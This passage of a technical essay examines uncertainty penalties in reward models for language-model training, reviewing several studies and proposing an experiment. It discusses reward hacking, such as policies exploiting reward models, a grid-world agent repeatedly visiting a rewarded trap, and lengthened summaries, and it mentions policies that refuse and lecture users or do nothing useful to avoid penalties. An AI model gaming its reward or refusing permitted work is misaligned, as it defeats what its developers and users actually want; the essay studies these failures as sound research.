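If developers know what divided the annotators, they can measure how much of the disagreement it explains. They train one reward model without that information and one with it, for example with a tag for each annotator, and compare how well the two predict held-out votes. In the car-ban example, a vote has an entropy of 0.81 bits without the tag and 0 with it. In real data, the tag would explain only part of the uncertainty. If the average fell from 0.90 bits to 0.75, stable differences between annotators would account for 0.15 bits, and the remaining 0.75 would still combine slips, context that nobody recorded, and the model's ignorance.

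The measured drop will usually be too small, because a model with more inputs needs more data. HelpSteer2 has around 50 labels per annotator. If annotators disagree on about a quarter of its pairs, each has labeled about a dozen of those, too few to learn much about anyone's taste. New users have no labels.

Annotator tags can still help compute a penalty when the policy isn't given the user's identity. The reward model can score an answer once for every annotator in the training set, and the spread of those scores directly estimates annotator disagreement. If several such models each average their scores over the same annotators, the spread between the averages estimates epistemic uncertainty.

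Clarifying the prompt works in the same way for ambiguous requests. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers to a request to act as a PostgreSQL server. Developers write two clearer versions of the request, one asking for a description and the other for a command line, and collect new votes on each. If nine in ten annotators choose one answer for the first version and nine in ten choose the other answer for the second, the average entropy of the votes falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits.

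The 0.53 bits of difference are the same quantity as the mutual information in the table of model predictions, computed with the same formula. There it measured ignorance, but here it measures ambiguity, which no number of votes on the original prompt would remove. What the formula measures depends on what one averages over, so the number alone is not enough to tell which kind of uncertainty it is.

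This approach takes the most human effort, because someone has to guess what is missing and then ask annotators again. A wrong guess also leaves the spread unchanged, so a spread that doesn't change isn't necessarily noise.

### Adding data and seeing what shrinks

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data and aleatoric uncertainty does not, so a developer can separate them by collecting more labels and measuring how much the error falls. For example, the developer can train the same reward model on 10,000 and then 20,000 labels and compare the errors on held-out ratings. Suppose the average squared error falls from 2.0 to 1.6. If the reducible part is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of labels, it was 0.8 at 10,000 labels, and an error of 1.2 will remain no matter how many labels are added.

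That answer depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the reducible part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the same two measurements imply an irreducible part of only 0.63. Training on 40,000 labels would help choose between the curves, but they predict errors of 1.40 and 1.32 there, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could hide.

Besides disagreement, the remaining error includes patterns that the network can't represent or that its inputs don't show, and ignorance about any topic the new labels didn't cover.

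The model's own uncertainty can't replace held-out error as a check, even though tracking it takes no extra labels on test items. An estimate that falls with more data shows that the networks have converged, but not that their predictions are correct. In the example with the fast-varying curve, the ensemble's variance became very small with enough data while its error did not.

### Doubts about the split itself

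Lisa Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that entropy and mutual information are questionable measures of the two uncertainties, and that adding the two into a total is also questionable. One problem is that mutual information can be higher for a model that has ruled out more possibilities. A model with no information about a pair, for which every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. A model that has narrowed the share to either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, has 0.53 bits. Variance has the same flaw, at 0.083 for the first model and 0.16 for the second. The first model is also assigned 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, although it has no information about whether people disagree.

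The size of the epistemic part also depends on where the probabilities lie. Two models that give 0.35 and 0.65 have a mutual information of 0.07 bits, while two that give 0.05 and 0.35, the same distance apart, have 0.11 bits. A given difference between models therefore produces a smaller epistemic part for contested pairs, where the average probability is near 0.5.

In practice, the two estimates tend to be correlated. In 2024, Bálint Mucsányi, Michael Kirchhof and Seong Joon Oh compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the paired estimates were so strongly correlated that no method gave a separate estimate for each source of uncertainty. Later that year, Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues argued that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have to cover more than two distinct quantities. They also argued that measures such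 as mutual information can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure, although they remain useful for choosing data. The results of Melo and colleagues are consistent with this last point.

An estimate of aleatoric uncertainty can also be correct when every prediction is wrong. Ahdritz and colleagues describe a predictor that is certain about every item and always wrong. If people are unanimous about each item, its aleatoric estimate of zero is exactly right. A reward model like this would predict that everybody likes an answer that everybody dislikes, and neither its aleatoric nor its epistemic estimate would trigger a penalty.

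These criticisms apply most strongly to uncertainty estimates that a model calculates from its own predictions. They matter less for double labels, where the epistemic part is a measurable squared error that anyone with a second set of votes can check. A penalty requires an estimate of how wrong the mean reward might be, not a general theory of uncertainty. Double labels provide something close to that estimate, but in votes rather than reward. The annotators are also the standard of correctness, so an exploit that fools all of them still counts as a good answer.

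### Has anyone put a separated estimate into a penalty?

*RewardUQ* lists six papers that penalize uncertain rewards. Four of them, including the one by Coste and colleagues, use the spread of an ensemble of ordinary scores, which is meant to capture only epistemic uncertainty. These ensembles have no variance heads, so they don't estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and whether they separate the two kinds depends partly on what counts as separation.

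Lou and colleagues have what they need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since each model in their ensemble predicts its own variance. But they concede that the two are usually hard to distinguish, and propose penalizing both. None of the other methods in this section seems to have been used in a reward penalty. Johnson's team tested pair prediction on pictures, synthetic text and the frozen lake, and Ahdritz's team tested higher-order calibration on pictures.

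For an ensemble of distributional reward models, a separated penalty would take one line of code, which would subtract the variance of the models' mean predictions from the reward and leave out the average of their predicted variances.

Double labels take more work to use because they give an error in the share of votes rather than in the reward. A developer could compare each answer with a fixed reference answer and convert the shares into rewards. True shares of 0.1 and 0.9 would become rewards of −2.2 and 2.2 relative to the reference. The conversion becomes unreliable when nearly everyone prefers the same answer, and optimization pushes a policy towards such answers.

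A simpler plan is to keep the ensemble and use double labels to correct its variance. On the pictures, this would multiply the variance by about 4 in the original version and about 11 in the harder one. Using one factor for all answers has the same effect as raising λ, which developers tune anyway, so the correction helps only if the factor differs between kinds of answer. Developers would therefore have to collect double labels on the policy's own answers at several stages of training and give each stage its own factor.

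## What happened when policies were trained with these penalties?

Researchers have trained policies with several kinds of uncertainty penalty, and most report better answers or less overoptimization. The penalty may have worked as intended, by keeping the policy away from answers that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The gains could also arise because an automated judge happens to give higher scores to the blander answers that a penalty favours, or because the penalty made the policy change more slowly.

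### Ensembles with clean and noisy labels

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against their five small reward models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and scored the results. They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus λ times the variance.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the plain average, the lowest score and the variance penalty all beat a typical single reward model on the final gold score. The improvement was up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a random quarter of the labels were wrong. Of the three, only the plain average overoptimized, and only with the noisy labels. Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The lowest score and the variance penalty both reduced it, but stopped it only when combined with a small KL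 penalty (a weight of 0.01). A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to stop it, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

The runs with clean labels are the best evidence for a purely epistemic effect. The gold model's scores decided every label, so the labels contained no disagreement to penalize, and the five models could differ only because of limited data and the randomness of training. PPO did better with the two cautious rules than with a single model. In best-of-n sampling with clean labels, the plain average gained about as much as the cautious rules, so most of the benefit there probably came from a more accurate score.

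With noisy labels, a policy trained with λ = 0.1 raised the variance among the five models by only about 20%, compared with two and a half times for a policy trained on the plain average. The penalty therefore kept the policy near answers on which the models agreed. But the wrong labels were spread evenly across all comparisons, so no prompt was more contested than another and the penalty had no contested answers to suppress.

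The ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data. But a quarter of the labels were wrong in all of these runs, so we can't tell from them how a penalty's effect depends on noise and data together.

### Ten reward models

In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk on work in progress, Gopalan (2024) described ten reward models that his group had trained independently on the same preference dataset. The models often gave quite different scores to the same answer, including a harmless one about Superman. He proposed limiting how far the policy moves towards answers whose scores vary between models, which he says is equivalent to maximizing a lower bound on the reward.

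He suggested that, besides limited data and random training, this variance may also come from people not having the kind of preferences that reward models assume. More data would not fix that, so a penalty on the variance may mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) defines risk as the probability that the optimized policy is truly worse than the policy it started from. A closely related paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, gives a toy example in which one option has a high but unreliable score. Training that ignores the variance has a 39% chance of producing a worse policy, compared with 0.15% for training that uses it. These percentages don't measure how much a language model would gain from using the variance.

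### A threshold on predicted variance

Lou and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against URM, penalizing any answer whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold. This uncertainty, which they call aleatoric, is the variance a single model predicts, summed over the rated attributes. Without the penalty, the trained policy beat its starting model in 60.2% of comparisons. With the penalty, it did better at all three thresholds they tried (10, 30 and 50), and best at 50. They suggest that the lower thresholds left the policy too few answers with acceptable uncertainty to learn from.

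The size of these thresholds suggests that the gain didn't come from avoiding disagreement. HelpSteer2, the training data for URM, has five attributes rated on a five-point scale. The variance of each attribute's ratings is at most 4, which occurs when half of the annotators give the lowest score and half the highest, so the total variance is at most 20. Unless the researchers rescaled the ratings, a predicted total above 30 or 50 can't describe human ratings and must come from a variance head that is extrapolating to unfamiliar text.

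If so, the most successful penalty affected only answers that the model couldn't score reliably, and never penalized disagreement that the model predicted accurately. This fits their own explanation that the gain came from avoiding out-of-distribution answers. At a threshold of 10, the penalty could have started to affect contested answers too, but disagreement can't explain why a threshold of 30 did worse than 50.

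URM was also tested with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy to prefer one answer to another without a reinforcement learning step. In each round, the policy wrote several answers to 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs. Training on all the pairs worked poorly and could even make the policy worse. Training on only the half with lower uncertainty gave better results than using a reward model that other researchers had trained to closely match the starting policy.

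The paper doesn't report a control with a random half of the pairs, which would show whether the choice of pairs mattered or only their number. It also doesn't report a control that kept the pairs with the largest gaps in score, which would show whether the variance helps beyond the scores. It trained policies only with single models and used the ensemble version of URM, which is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, only for best-of-n sampling, so these results can't be used to compare the two kinds of penalty.

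GPT-4 decided the win rates by scoring each answer on understanding of the request, helpfulness, language and safety. Its instructions list "no politically sensitive information" among the criteria for a safe answer. A policy that learned to avoid taking sides on the car ban could gain points under this rule, so the test might count suppressing contested answers as an improvement.

### Penalizing overlap

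Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on prompts from Anthropic's HH dataset and compared it with GPT-4o, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Their penalty on PURM's rewards is 10 times an answer's average overlap with answers the policy wrote earlier in training. The table shows each method's highest win rate and the training step where it occurred.

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Training step |
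|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.6% | – |
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Average of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
| Average of five minus half their variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| BRME, lowest of several heads | 40.7% | 832 |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The ensembles postponed the decline but hardly raised the peak, a weaker result than Coste and colleagues obtained with a gold model. PURM did best on both measures. The steps in the table are all multiples of 64, presumably the interval between evaluations. If so, PURM peaked only one evaluation later than the ensembles. The table gives one number per method, with no range over repeated runs.

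PURM's advantage comes from the penalty. With a penalty weight of 0, it performed about as well as the single Bradley-Terry model, and with a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. Replacing the overlap with the predicted standard deviation lowered the win rate, and so did drawing the reward at random from the predicted distribution. The standard deviation is the more direct measure of disagreement, so its lower win rate is mild evidence that PURM's advantage didn't come from penalizing disagreement.

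But the overlap penalty may have worked for a reason other than penalizing uncertainty. Suppose the earlier answers all have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A new answer with the same mean and standard deviation has an overlap of 1 and a penalized reward of −10. A new answer with the same standard deviation but a mean of 2 has an overlap of 0.14 and a penalized reward of 0.6. The penalty has widened the gap between the two answers from 2 to 10.6, about as much as multiplying the reward by five would. An answer with a mean of −2 gets −3.4, so the policy would favour this bad answer over an average one.

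The overlap measure also counts a contested answer as less uncertain than an average one. Here that would add 3.1 points to the score of a contested answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. These effects would be smaller in real training, where the earlier answers have many different means. Still, the gain can't be attributed to either kind of uncertainty until someone compares the penalty with an ordinary reward of the same effective strength.

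In two examples from the paper, the policy trained on the single model refused and lectured the user, while the PURM policy answered. One user had asked how much alcohol they could drink per day, and the other how to get free clothes. One might expect a penalty on disagreement to cause more refusals, not fewer, but this result could be explained if the overlap spares contested answers. However, the examples were chosen to illustrate the paper's point, and the paper doesn't report how often either policy refuses.

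They also told the judge not to mark answers down for being long, so it might miss an exploit like the lengthened summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### Both kinds in a grid world

Singha tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately, in small simulated worlds. In the simplest one, an agent has 40 steps to cross a 6 × 6 grid. The goal is worth 10 points and every ordinary step costs 0.1. A trap on the way gives 4 points each time the agent visits it, although the true objective counts these visits as bad. Five estimates of the future reward for each move provide the epistemic uncertainty, and three synthetic annotators provide the aleatoric uncertainty. The agent usually chooses the move with the highest

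average estimate / (1 + 2 × [0.5 × spread of estimates + 0.5 × spread of annotators])

The table shows how often the trained agent visited the trap with each part of the discount.

| Discount based on | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 ± 2.1 |
| Spread of annotators only | 9 ± 2.3 |
| Spread of estimates only | 4 ± 1.5 |
| Both | 0 ± 1 |

Calculating both uncertainties without using them to discount the reward still left 13.5 visits. Penalizing either kind of uncertainty alone helped, with the epistemic penalty helping more, and penalizing both worked best. No other experiment here separates the two in this way.

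The annotators' contribution comes from how she built them. In her appendix, each annotator's score is the true reward plus noise. For one of the three annotators, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at a trap and 0.2 everywhere else, so the three scores spread nearly three times as widely at the trap as elsewhere. Disagreement marks the exploit by design. Her assumption that reward errors grow with disagreement is therefore true in this world, but the experiment doesn't test whether it is true of people. The annotators are also right on average, so an agent that used their average score as its reward could have avoided the trap without any penalty.

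The four rows also differ in how strongly they discount the reward. Removing one term from the denominator weakens the discount, and she doesn't report increasing the weight on the remaining term to compensate. The combination may have performed best because it discounted the reward most, not because the agent needs both signals.

A harsh enough rule can succeed by making the agent do nothing useful. The agent with the full discount had a true return of −4.0, the same as wandering for 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the trap or the goal. But its observed return was 9.1, the return for walking straight from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between the two returns, although they differ by 13.1.

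On a 10 × 10 grid, the agent earned an average reward of 1.23 per episode, compared with 8.3 for the direct route. Singha interprets the low reward as a sign that the agent avoided the traps, but it also suggests that the agent seldom reached the goal. An agent that avoids traps but never reaches the goal would get a perfect score on a count of trap visits, just as a language model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a count of reward exploits.

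She also tested the method on simulated walking robots. Other algorithms reached returns of about 350 by exploiting the physics, while hers stayed near 110, the return of a reference policy she had trained to move smoothly. She compared aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty only on trap visits in the grid.

### What each design can distinguish

None of these experiments reports results for contested prompts separately. They differ in what they penalized and in how they measured success.

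| Study | Penalty | Tests of each part alone | Refusals or hedging | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Variance among five models | None | No measure | Gold reward model |
| Lou and colleagues | Variance predicted by one model | None | No measure | GPT-4 |
| Sun and colleagues | Overlap of predicted distributions | Overlap or standard deviation | Two examples | GPT-4o mini |
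| Singha | Spread of estimates and of annotators | Yes | No measure | Simulated true reward |

The results for policies trained with RVPO and with anchor labels don't isolate the effect of penalizing disagreement among people either, because RVPO penalized variance among fixed requirements and the anchor labels came from automated scores.

The gains seem to come from penalizing the reward model's ignorance, since ensembles helped even when the labels were clean, and URM's thresholds were too high for human ratings to reach. I would put more weight on the ensemble results, because the argument about URM depends on my reading of its units. I know of no published result in which a language model improved because a penalty steered it away from disagreement among people.

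### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To separate the two effects, researchers would need to control disagreement and the amount of data independently. They could simulate the annotators with two gold models that have different tastes, for example in the length of answers, and let three quarters of the annotators follow one and a quarter follow the other. Each annotator would rate an answer by

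rating = population average + d × (own gold score − population average)

where d sets the degree of disagreement. At d = 0 everyone gives the same rating, and at d = 1 the two camps are fully apart. For the car-ban answer, with gold scores of 2 and −2, the ratings would be 1 and 1 at d = 0, 1.5 and −0.5 at d = 0.5, and 2 and −2 at d = 1. The variance rises from 0 to 0.75 to 3 while the mean stays at 1. Ratings are better than comparisons here, because with comparisons the learned mean would change with d as well.

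The researchers would then divide the prompts into topics and randomly assign each topic few or many labels and a low or high d. They should train the same reward models on all topics, so that the penalty can single out the contested ones.

They would train several copies of a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance, then optimize policies with no penalty, a penalty on the average predicted variance, a penalty on the variance of the means, or both penalties. The table shows what should happen if each penalty responds only to its own kind of uncertainty, except that when labels are few, disagreement in the labels unavoidably has a small effect on the variance of the means.

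| Topic | Penalty on predicted variance | Penalty on variance of means |
|---|---|---|
| Many labels, low d | Little change | Little change |
| Many labels, high d | Blander answers | Little change |
| Few labels, low d | Little change | Less overoptimization |
| Few labels, high d | Blander answers | Less overoptimization, slightly blander answers |

If URM's results carry over, penalizing predicted variance would also reduce overoptimization on topics with few labels, because the variance head responds to unfamiliar text. This would show that predicted variance is a crude indicator of epistemic uncertainty, and the rows with many labels would show the drawbacks of penalizing it.

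Overoptimization and diversity need separate measures. For overoptimization, the researchers would track how far the population's average gold score falls from its peak. For diversity, they could draw 100 answers to each prompt, count how many take each side, refuse, or give only an overview, and report the average score in each camp. With both measures, they could see when a policy reduces overoptimization but fails the minority. The gold models supply the scores, so no automated judge has to decide whether an overview is better than an argument, but someone would still have to check a sample of the counts by hand.

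The penalties also have to be equally strong, or the comparison would repeat the problem in the grid world. One can tune each λ until the policies have moved the same KL distance from the starting model. A useful control would subtract from each answer's reward the uncertainty of another, randomly chosen answer. This penalty has the same typical size but is unrelated to the answer being scored, so any gain from it would come from slowing the policy down.

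With best-of-n sampling, researchers could generate answers once and rank them again for every penalty and every λ, because the answers don't depend on the penalty. Coste and colleagues used about 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. PPO would still need separate runs. Researchers couldn't skip them, because the ensemble penalties that stopped overoptimization in best-of-n sampling only reduced it in PPO without an added KL penalty.
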